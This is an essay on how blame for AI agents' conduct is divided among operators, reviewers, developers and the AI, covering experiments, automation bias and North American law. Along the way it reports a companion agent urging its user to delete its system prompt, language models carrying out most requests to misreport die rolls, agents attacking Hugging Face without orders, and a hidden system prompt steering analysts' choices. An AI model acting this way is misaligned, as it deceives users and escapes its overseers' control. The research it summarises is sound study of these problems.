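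Swapping the roles showed that people hold a human to a higher standard for the same conduct. Participants gave Brown a blame rating of 93.9 for choosing to hack the bank after a vague request, and gave the AI 73.7 for the same choice. When one explicitly ordered the other to do it, Brown's rating was about 87 whether he gave the order or obeyed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. That seems plausible, though the version where the AI gives the order also describes it as "rogue", which may have raised its blame rating.

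Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether humans get more blame than machines for the same act. Stuart and Kneer (2021) ran one with 513 participants. According to Carro and Lagnado's summary, a robot got less blame than a person or a corporation for the same decision. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham tested stories about driving, medicine and the military on 628 people. Breaking a rule raised blame in this experiment too, but by about as much for machines as for humans. The result probably depends on the setting, and neither experiment involved an agent whose operator could rewrite its instructions.

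### Adding a developer or splitting the AI in two

Carro and Lagnado left the company that developed the AI out of their first three studies but included it in a fourth, with 160 new participants. In one version, Brown orders the hack, and the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Brown got 87.5 for blame, the developer 77.8 and the AI 49.2. In the other version, Brown makes the vague request and goes grocery shopping, and the developer had skipped proper security tests. There the developer got the most blame, at 82.2, followed by the AI at 68.5 and Brown at 36.4.

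Participants here blamed Brown 13 points less for the vague request than those in the study without a developer, although leaving the AI unsupervised should have made him look worse. Blame for the AI hardly changed. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human in the story takes blame away from other humans but not from the AI. The evidence is thin because the drop for Brown was barely significant (p = 0.044), came from comparing two separately recruited groups, and did not differ significantly from the change for the AI.

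A fifth study described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that carries out the plan. After the vague request, the tool got 79.3, the model 69.9 and Brown only 28.2, which is 21 points less than when the AI was a single system. When he had ordered the hack, the split did not help him, and he got 92.9. A company whose vague instruction led to a bad outcome might therefore look better, without saying anything false, by describing its agent in more detail as a planner, a memory and a payment tool.

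### What this suggests about hidden edits

If the kettle shop's manager had told the agent outright to refuse the refund, the case would resemble Brown's order to hack the bank. But the customer would see only an agent that appears to have considered her case and chosen, which resembles the version with the vague request. If she judges as the participants did, she would give the manager a blame rating of about 50 instead of about 87, and the agent about 74 instead of about 47.

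This is an inference that the experiments did not test. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what Brown and the AI had done. The real shift could be larger, because participants knew that Brown existed, while the customer may not know that a manager was involved. It could also be smaller, because refusing a refund is much less serious than robbing a bank, and a customer who has never heard of the manager can still blame the shop.

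No published experiment appears to have hidden a staff edit from people and then measured whom they blamed. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may attribute behaviour to a model when it comes from the system prompt, and note that there is little evidence on how these prompts shape people's perceptions.

Two experiments each contain part of the design needed to test whom people blame. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants thought an autonomous AI was working through moral dilemmas with them, but a hidden person was triggering prerecorded messages in a robotic voice. The researchers measured how far participants went along with the messages. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one group learned only that it was talking to an AI. Another group also saw the chatbot's full instructions, which told it to change the person's opinion and not to admit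 this during the conversation. The fuller disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive, but the experiment did not measure blame. To measure it, researchers could have a hidden person steer an agent into refusing participants a small payment, tell half of them about the steering, and ask everyone who was at fault.

Research on robots comes closest to testing how a false impression of autonomy affects blame. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot about as much as factors in the environment when the researchers presented it as non-autonomous, and almost as much as the human when they presented it as autonomous. If a description can change blame that much, a shop that advertises its agent as independent may be protecting its managers from blame. But the same paper cites a study in which people gave more responsibility to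 partners that seemed to have less agency.

People can also blame humans too much. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that observers assign more responsibility to a person who could in theory have taken control from the AI, even if that person had no time to do so. If a shop tells customers that its staff can edit the agent at any moment, customers might therefore blame staff for refusals that nobody influenced. Telling a customer whether someone had changed the rule that led the agent to refuse her request would help more.

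### People who build an agent and still see it choose

Knowing how an agent works does not always stop people from seeing its actions as its own choices. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions, adding features such as memory files, timers and tools. One had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. Later, her agent woke up on the schedule she had set and searched the school's website. She was deeply moved, and said that "waking him up was programmed" but that what he did next was "something he decided at that moment".

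She was partly right. Nobody had told the agent to look up the school, so it would be wrong to say she had planned the search. But the search probably would not have happened if she hadn't given the agent a timer and access to the web, or if it had no record of her remark. Her explanation also roughly matches how such programs work. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects and found that the program typically creates an occasion to act and the model decides what to do. The companion program pulse, for example, wakes its model on a timer and lets it choose among exploring, creating something, contacting the user and resting.

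Developers can script part of what looks like the agent's own reaction. In the companion app Miru, the prompt describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and the program adjusts the companion's mood as the absence grows. A user who returns after a week to a hurt-sounding message may think that the agent drew its own conclusion, when a developer suggested it in advance. The program pulse saves a short note even when its model has chosen to rest. The model later reads the note and can tell the user about its quiet afternoon, as if it had a life between conversations.

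Sometimes the agent influences its own configuration. One participant deleted much of her system prompt at the "strong suggestion" of the agent, which had called the text too controlling. If a missing instruction later caused the agent to misbehave, she would have made the edit responsible, but only because the agent had complained. Another participant noticed that her companion no longer expressed itself as it used to. She suspected a change to the underlying model but could not confirm it, and eventually stopped using the system for a while. Even people who write an agent's instructions may not be able to find out what another company has changed.

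These interviews can't show how common such views are. All ten participants were women aged 19 to 37, and the researchers recruited them on one social media platform because they had posted about their companions. Nine described their agents as romantic partners, so they may have been much readier to see an agent's behaviour as a choice than a customer in a dispute over a kettle. Six had no programming experience before they started, and they may have understood their own timers and files better than they understood the model. The researchers did not check what participants said about their set-ups, and they read the twelve projects' code without running it. The study is still good evidence that a person can credit the agent with the choice while understanding the mechanism.

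### Human-like names and wording

People see intentions in much simpler things than AI agents. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel in which viewers watched a few geometric shapes move around a screen and told a story of pursuit, fear and escape.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether seeing a mind in an AI affects blame. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 40.5% to the programmers, 34.8% to the company, 16.9% to the government and 7.8% to the AI. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 percentage points less for the company.

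That is only a correlation, and people who already want to blame an AI may describe it as more like a person. In a follow-up experiment, Joo therefore had one group read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog, while the other group read about a nameless program. Joo concludes from the three studies that perceiving a mind in an AI increases the blame it gets. It is less clear whether companies benefit. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a summary of the research, reports less blame for the company only when participants had to divide 100% of the blame, which meant that giving the AI a larger share left less for someone else.

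*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports that describing an art-making AI in human terms led people to assign less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist. If agents follow the same pattern, a shop that gives its agent a name and a personality might shift blame from itself to the company that built the model. Andon Labs, which let its agent sign as "Luna, Owner", could then have unintentionally shifted blame to Anthropic.

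Grammar alone seems to have less effect. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. The cure put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the program only generated the recommendation and was described as the company's tool. The 122 students in the final sample rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

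The AI's average responsibility rating was 49.9 when the text made it the actor and 49.1 when it was a tool. The company's averages were 72.1 and 69.3, so participants held the company slightly more responsible when the AI was the actor, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers then used a statistical model that was better suited to such unevenly spread ratings and accounted for experience with AI. In that model, wording that made the AI the actor lowered the company's rated responsibility (p = 0.036) and, among people with little AI experience, raised the AI's (p = 0.032). This is weak evidence, because both p-values are close to the usual cut-off and the plain averages do not show the effect. Petersen (2025) later reported in a dissertation that such wording can increase an AI's perceived responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones.

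If the wording matters that little, the headlines saying an AI had fired a worker misled readers more by leaving out the staff's messages than by their phrasing.

### Whether a firm gets off more lightly

In the most relevant experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), participants made decisions that affected other people's pay. The results suggest that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated to a machine than when they had delegated to a person. A firm could therefore reasonably hope that customers will forgive its AI's mistake more readily than an employee's. This is stronger evidence than ratings of an imaginary crime because money was at stake, but the people who punished were laboratory participants, not a firm's customers. A closer test would show customers the same wrong refusal from either a clerk or an AI agent.

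*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked users who was responsible for manipulative chatbot behaviour. Some pointed to the company's design decisions and motives, while others treated the model as an independent actor. Six participants also held the user responsible for blindly trusting a chatbot whose flattery led to a bad outcome. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when they explained who was responsible for an error.

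Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI 73.7 out of 100, while Joo's gave it only 7.8%. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since Joo's participants had to divide a fixed total and could assign part of it to a company. Participants judged the company or developer harshly whenever it was an option. It got the most blame of anyone in the version where the AI chose to hack the bank, the most responsibility in the story about Dr. A.I., and over a third of the total in Joo's study.

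A customer who does not know about a manager's hidden edit may put some of the blame on the agent, but she will probably blame the shop most, as an organization rather than any particular person in it. The concealment therefore benefits the manager more than the shop.

People may also treat success and failure differently. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. It compared people who used a standard language model with people who used one trained on their own earlier work. Users of the personalised model generally got more credit for good results. They got no more blame for harmful results, with a partial exception in China. An operator who has carefully adjusted an agent might likewise get more credit when it does well but no more blame when it does harm. The comparison is loose, however,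 because training a model on one's own writing shows skill but is little evidence that one wanted the harm, whereas a manager who orders refusals clearly wants them.

A person who shares control with a machine can also draw blame away from the firm. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people blamed the car industry less when a human and a machine shared control of the car and both made a mistake, but not when only the machine made one. If the same holds for AI agents, a company that built a bad one could receive less blame by having a clerk approve each decision, even though such reviewers often defer to the machine.

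### How vague goals encourage cheating

Observers blame a person less for a vague request than for an explicit order. People also behave differently when they can give vague instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten die rolls and were paid for each, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled.

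Of those who reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reports to a simple program. When they had to write out what the program should report for each possible roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose a set of examples for it to learn from, about 50% did. A third group set a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15% of them chose full accuracy, so about 85% asked for at least some cheating. In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same among the half who delegated.

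The researchers argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and a dial lets them cheat without spelling it out. The size of the effect is less certain. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who picked at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Carelessness can't explain the whole pattern, because about three-quarters of the participants who filled in rules chose the only fully honest combination out of more than 46,000. But an honest rule is easy to recognise, whereas someone might set a dial near the middle without thinking of it as a request to lie.

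The results are less dramatic when people instruct an AI in ordinary language, as most operators do. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, but they did not clearly ask for more of it from the AI. In a similar experiment on tax, people told the AI to declare 82.9% of their income on average and the human to declare 85.0%, a small difference that would still matter across a whole country's taxes. Switching from instructing a person to instructing an AI may therefore be less dangerous than giving managers an interface where they can simply set a target.

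The larger difference was in how often helpers followed instructions to cheat as much as possible. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models in the study carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and about 95% in the die-roll experiment. Ending the request with a sentence that explicitly forbade false reports worked best to reduce cheating, though it did not always work. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a shop that replaces its clerks with an agent may lose people who would have objected to a dishonest rule.

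Operators can also get dishonest results without giving a dishonest instruction, by choosing a dishonest agent. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how various human and machine agents had reported earlier die rolls and let them pick one. Participants preferred the dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A firm that tries several models and keeps the one that pays out the fewest refunds would be doing much the same thing, even if its system prompt contained no dishonest instructions.

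A manager could therefore benefit from writing "protect our margins" instead of "refuse valid claims". The vaguer instruction is easier to write, and if the agent then refuses valid claims, even people who read the instruction will probably blame the manager less than if it had been explicit.

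## Automation bias and the human reviewer

If the kettle shop has a clerk approve every refusal, she might catch the manager's bad rule, however vaguely the manager wrote it. But she has to check the customer's claim herself instead of just reading the agent's answer and agreeing. Automation bias makes her less likely to check, though experiments disagree about how strong the effect is.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the agent pays an obviously fraudulent claim without comment and the clerk lets it through. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when the clerk approves a refusal even though the customer's photo of the broken kettle is in the file.

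### The flight simulator experiments

The idea comes largely from aviation research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when something needed a response. There were 100 such events over eight short flights.

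Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong direction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six wrong directions.

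The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind trust in it doesn't explain their errors. Those who felt that it had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors, but they reported this feeling after the flights and may have been explaining their mistakes in hindsight.

The paper's abstract says that students without the aid outperformed the others, but Skitka's figures show that this was true only where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid got about 89 right and the others about 84. A firm could reasonably accept worse results where the aid fails in exchange for better results overall. But the students added almost nothing as a check on the aid, which would have got 88 right alone. They corrected between five and six of its twelve failures and made about five mistakes on events it had got right.

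Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 other students. Adding a second crew member did not help, nor did putting "Verify" beside every direction or telling students they must verify the directions. Explaining the two errors to students beforehand reduced the average number of wrong directions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards the same pilots said the warning alone would not be enough reason to shut down an engine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to remember supporting signs that had never appeared. A clerk may therefore sincerely but wrongly say she checked the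 file.

### Professionals and an agent with a planted preference

One recent experiment comes close to testing a hidden edit. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial for Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts each did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. They had to estimate whether an advice service had helped a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options.

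KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the researchers used a hidden system prompt to make the agent favour one option in each decision, chosen by coin flip. The prompt also told the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

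The effect on that final recommendation is less certain. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The trial is good evidence that people defer to the agent, but because both options were defensible, it doesn't show that they would have accepted bad advice.

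The analysts also had reasons to trust the agent. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. A firm that took the agent away to protect its analysts' independence would probably get worse analyses.

### When people reject good advice

Other experiments find more distrust of AI than deference to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public. Participants first made an identification, then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, a reluctance researchers call algorithm aversion. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but their training does not seem to have made them more willing to accept correct advice.

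Medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 7% understates how easily bad advice misled them, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

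Neither result is very reassuring about the clerk, who sees the agent's refusal first. In both experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this order reduces over-reliance.

Who the reviewers are and how much work it takes to disagree also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work, while much of the evidence for the bias came from online workers with no stake in the answer. The Anthropic trial is an exception, perhaps because its experts had no wrong option to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and were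 less likely to correct mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

A shop that lets the clerk approve with one click but makes her fill in a form to disagree therefore invites commission errors. Asking the agent for its reasons may not help. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. A clerk can quickly verify "the order is 40 days old", but not "this customer's behaviour suggests abuse".

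Nor does a distrustful clerk solve the problem. If she overturns refusals because she dislikes the software, she will overturn correct ones too.

### How one opinion can look like two

Automation bias could make a manager's hidden preference look like the result of an independent review. The manager puts the preference into the agent's instructions or sends it in a message, and the agent presents it as its own recommendation, usually with reasons. A clerk who doesn't know the manager was involved then mistakes the recommendation for independent analysis and approves it. Anyone who looks at the file sees that the agent and the clerk agreed, and the manager may even feel vindicated.

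A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of all disputed claims deserve a refusal, and that the manager, the agent and the clerk would each judge a claim correctly 80% of the time. If the agent and the clerk judge independently and both favour refusal, the chance that they are right is:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

But suppose the manager has judged the claim and told the agent to refuse it, the agent obeys, and the clerk copies the agent. Only one person has judged the claim, so the chance that the refusal is right is 80%. The share of refusals that are wrong has more than tripled, from 6% to 20%.

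The clerk might sometimes judge a claim herself. In the Anthropic trial, an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If the clerk copies the agent 72% of the time and judges the rest of the claims herself, her approval raises the chance only slightly, to 83%.

| How the refusal came about | Chance that it is right |
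|---|---|
| The agent and the clerk judge the claim independently | 94% |
| The manager judges it, the agent obeys, and the clerk copies the agent 72% of the time | 83% |
| The manager judges it, the agent obeys, and the clerk always copies the agent | 80% |
| The manager orders every claim refused unseen, the agent obeys, and the clerk always copies the agent | 50% |

The file looks the same in all four cases. The real difference is probably smaller, because the agent and the clerk work from the same order record and would make some of the same mistakes even without an edit. An agent may also disregard a hint that the evidence clearly contradicts.

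The direct evidence covers only part of this argument. The Anthropic trial shows that a hidden instruction can pass through an agent and become a professional's stated opinion, usually with no mention of the agent. But the analysts worked alongside the agent for about an hour, whereas the clerk sees only a finished recommendation. The hidden preference also came from researchers, not from a manager with something to gain. A closer experiment would have staff plant a wrong rule, then compare how often reviewers catch it when they are told about the edit and when they are not.

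A review can also fail when the reviewers know about the staff's messages but want the same outcome, as may have happened at Andon Labs. A legal duty of human oversight, such as the EU AI Act's, will not achieve much if the reviewer shares the manager's preference or can't see it.

IT之家 reports that the researchers suggest having the agent present the best case for both sides or ask for the user's view first. Asking first is probably the better protection, because an operator that can plant a preference can also remove an instruction to argue both sides. It would work particularly well if the shop's software hid the recommendation until the clerk had recorded her own view. She might still switch to the agent's recommendation, as many analysts did, but the file would show the change. The shop could also give her a random sample of claims without any recommendation. If she approves most of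 them while the agent refuses most similar ones, somebody should check the agent's instructions.

### The moral crumple zone

If a refusal turns out to be wrong, the clerk whose name is on it may take the blame for a system they barely control. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France jet in 2009. A few famous accidents can show that this happens, but not how often. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) adds that American rules hold pilots legally responsible for a flight even while software does almost all the flying.

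The idea is compatible with experiments in which a human got less blame once the AI appeared to have chosen the method, because both can happen in the same case. For example, a customer might blame the AI while the shop disciplines the clerk, and nobody asks about the manager's role.

Some workers say they are already in this position. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports on interviews that Christine Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu conducted with 16 American workers who used AI in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs the system made the decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One finance worker complained that it "kind of leaves us in the dark". A participant in management said that departing from the system's output "feels like the decision that needs defending", which gives reviewers another reason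 to agree with the system. The researchers chose the interviews to show contrasting cases, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common this is.

### Naming one owner per agent

Managers in a Wharton study said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI goes wrong, according to *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026). A common remedy is to make one person responsible for each agent. Pluralsight's *AI accountability* recommends that every agent in use have a clearly identified human owner, not just a team, and Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* gives similar advice.

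In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published the views of an international panel of 29 experts. According to SmarterArticles, 21 agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail", five disagreed and three were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents deciding makes it easier for firms and governments to "launder responsibility". Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily.ai, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction".

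Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, saying that such governance "does not necessarily fail". He seems to have objected at least partly to the certainty of the statement. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo took a middle position. She would not treat agents as autonomous in high-stakes decisions, but thought that "it may be just fine" elsewhere. That is sensible for small refunds, where a shop might give its agent a budget and tolerate some mistakes. It doesn't help with a hidden edit, because the agent is then less autonomous than it appears, however small the refund. The vote records informed opinions on a loosely worded claim, and it can't establish which forms of governance fail.

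The panel article recommends naming a human accountable for every decision and also governing the whole system, including the developers who built the agent and the firm that uses it. These recommendations are hard to combine. SmarterArticles points out that a firm can name a person far more easily than it can share responsibility across a system, so firms may do only the former.

Naming someone as responsible may not make them check more carefully either. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Writing the clerk's name on a form does not necessarily make her feel accountable.

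Without a named owner, a manager and a supplier can each blame the other indefinitely. Naming one is fair if the owner can see every staff edit, reject it and stop the agent. The owner also has to keep that control over time. Pluralsight warns that an agent's tools, data and autonomy can all change within months while the record of who owns it stays the same.

If the kettle shop names the clerk as the person responsible, she will answer for a rule she has never seen. Naming the manager would place responsibility on the person who wrote the rule, though the manager still can't control how a supplier's next model will interpret it.

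## North American law on blaming the AI and on faking its autonomy

A shop can name anyone as its AI agent's owner, but an unhappy customer can still sue the shop. In Canada and the United States, a firm that defends itself by blaming the AI will usually lose. It can still matter a great deal whether the staff or the agent made the choice. Some firms have also got into trouble for claiming that their AI worked alone when people were doing the work.

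### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights there and back and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the difference.

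In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a now-famous phrase that was his summary and not the airline's wording. He called the argument "remarkable".

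Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website, and the airline as responsible for everything on the website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Customers, he reasoned, have no duty to check one part of a company's site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88. Two of the sums are off by $10, both at Moffatt's expense.)

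The case is less important than its fame suggests. In a note to fellow lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee argued for the airline, and the decision does not bind any court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) describes it as a small step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

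The chatbot in Moffatt may not have been an AI. Rivers never calls it one, and Air Canada gave him no information about how it worked. An employee may have typed the wrong answer into a script. If so, anyone who cites Moffatt as an example of an AI's mistake is blaming software for a person's error. Rivers did not need to find out, since the airline was liable either way.

His reasoning would help the customer with the broken kettle only if the shop's agent had misled her. Her claim would look much like Moffatt's if the agent told her on Monday that the shop refunds opened goods, she bought the kettle because of that, and the manager changed the rule on Tuesday. But if the agent accurately applied a harsh rule that she had never asked about, she would have to rely on her contract or consumer law.

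### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has since written a similar principle into its Civil Code. The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that the plaintiff says caused harm. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

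AB 316 leaves every other defence in place. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that another person or company was at fault. The law also does not make anyone automatically liable, because a plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cites one possible basis for such a claim, the much older rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

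So AB 316 may have changed little. In a letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters said the bill would clarify "what even the opposition agrees should be the law". Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and reports that some AI developers had tried to use the defence. Even if the defence would have failed, the ban spares plaintiffs the cost of arguing against it.

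The banned argument is most likely to return as a claim about foreseeability. If the shop's agent, without being told to, publishes a customer's home address to shame her for returning too many goods, the shop can't argue that it is blameless because the agent acted on its own. But it can argue, using much the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen a refund agent doing this. As with Matthias's responsibility gap, the answer may depend on whether the judge asks if this particular post was foreseeable or if any leak of private data was. California's own suit against OpenAI may give courts an early chance to say how far the defence extends.

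### What AB 316 means for a staff edit

If a shop's manager rewrites the agent's instructions, a court does not have to decide whether that "modified" the AI, because it is enough that the shop used it. The word "modified" could matter more for an outsider, such as a consultant who writes the shop's system prompt but never runs the agent.

The edit also does little for the shop's defence against the customer, because either the shop's manager made a bad rule or the shop used an agent that made one up. The edit matters much more if the customer also sues the company that supplied the model. The defendants may then blame each other, though not the AI's autonomy. The supplier will want to show that the manager's edit caused the harm, and the shop will want to show that the model would have refused even without the edit.

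A replay test would be useful evidence here. In a civil case, a party usually has to show that its account is more likely than not. In the kettle example, about 89% of the refusals needed the edit, which easily passes. But suppose the agent had refused in 90% of runs with the edit and in half of them without it:

(0.9 − 0.5) / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

The edit would then have nearly doubled the refusals, but this particular customer would still, more likely than not, have been refused without it. A judge might not rely on the arithmetic alone. Californian courts generally ask whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and an edit that accounts for 44% of the refusals could perhaps qualify.

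The customer can mostly leave this argument to the defendants. For financial losses such as the price of a kettle, California generally lets an injured person collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. But she has to sue, and few people sue over so small a loss. AB 316 does not require the shop to tell her about the edit.

### The Federal Trade Commission on "rogue" agents

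Federal regulators have adopted a similar position without a new law. On September 25, 2026, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin that he would resist describing agents as having wills of their own. He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*).

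The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It generally does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive or harm anyone, so an agent's independence is a poor excuse. But to call a practice unfair, it must show, among other things, a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, which may be difficult when the agents' target was another company.

Ferguson also said that in many cases where companies had announced that their agents broke loose, the audit trails showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". This doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not ordered. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, writes that nobody at the companies had even suggested such crimes. Ferguson was right that people set the agents to work, but he went too far in suggesting that those people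 chose the targets. His argument did not need this claim, because someone who swings a hammer carelessly is responsible even if they hit something they didn't aim at.

Ferguson used to be more protective of AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson opposed the FTC's 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and that the agency cancelled the settlement once he was in charge. His two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers might have misused its tool, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself.

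Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported the FTC's inquiry on September 30 in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. In mid-October, an agency spokesperson confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena is a demand for information, not an accusation, and the agency reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

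Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now face a de facto federal standard requiring permanent logs of who authorised each task and with what limits. Ferguson's conference remark is weak support for that conclusion because it binds nobody. But a company that has to answer a subpoena will be better off with such logs.

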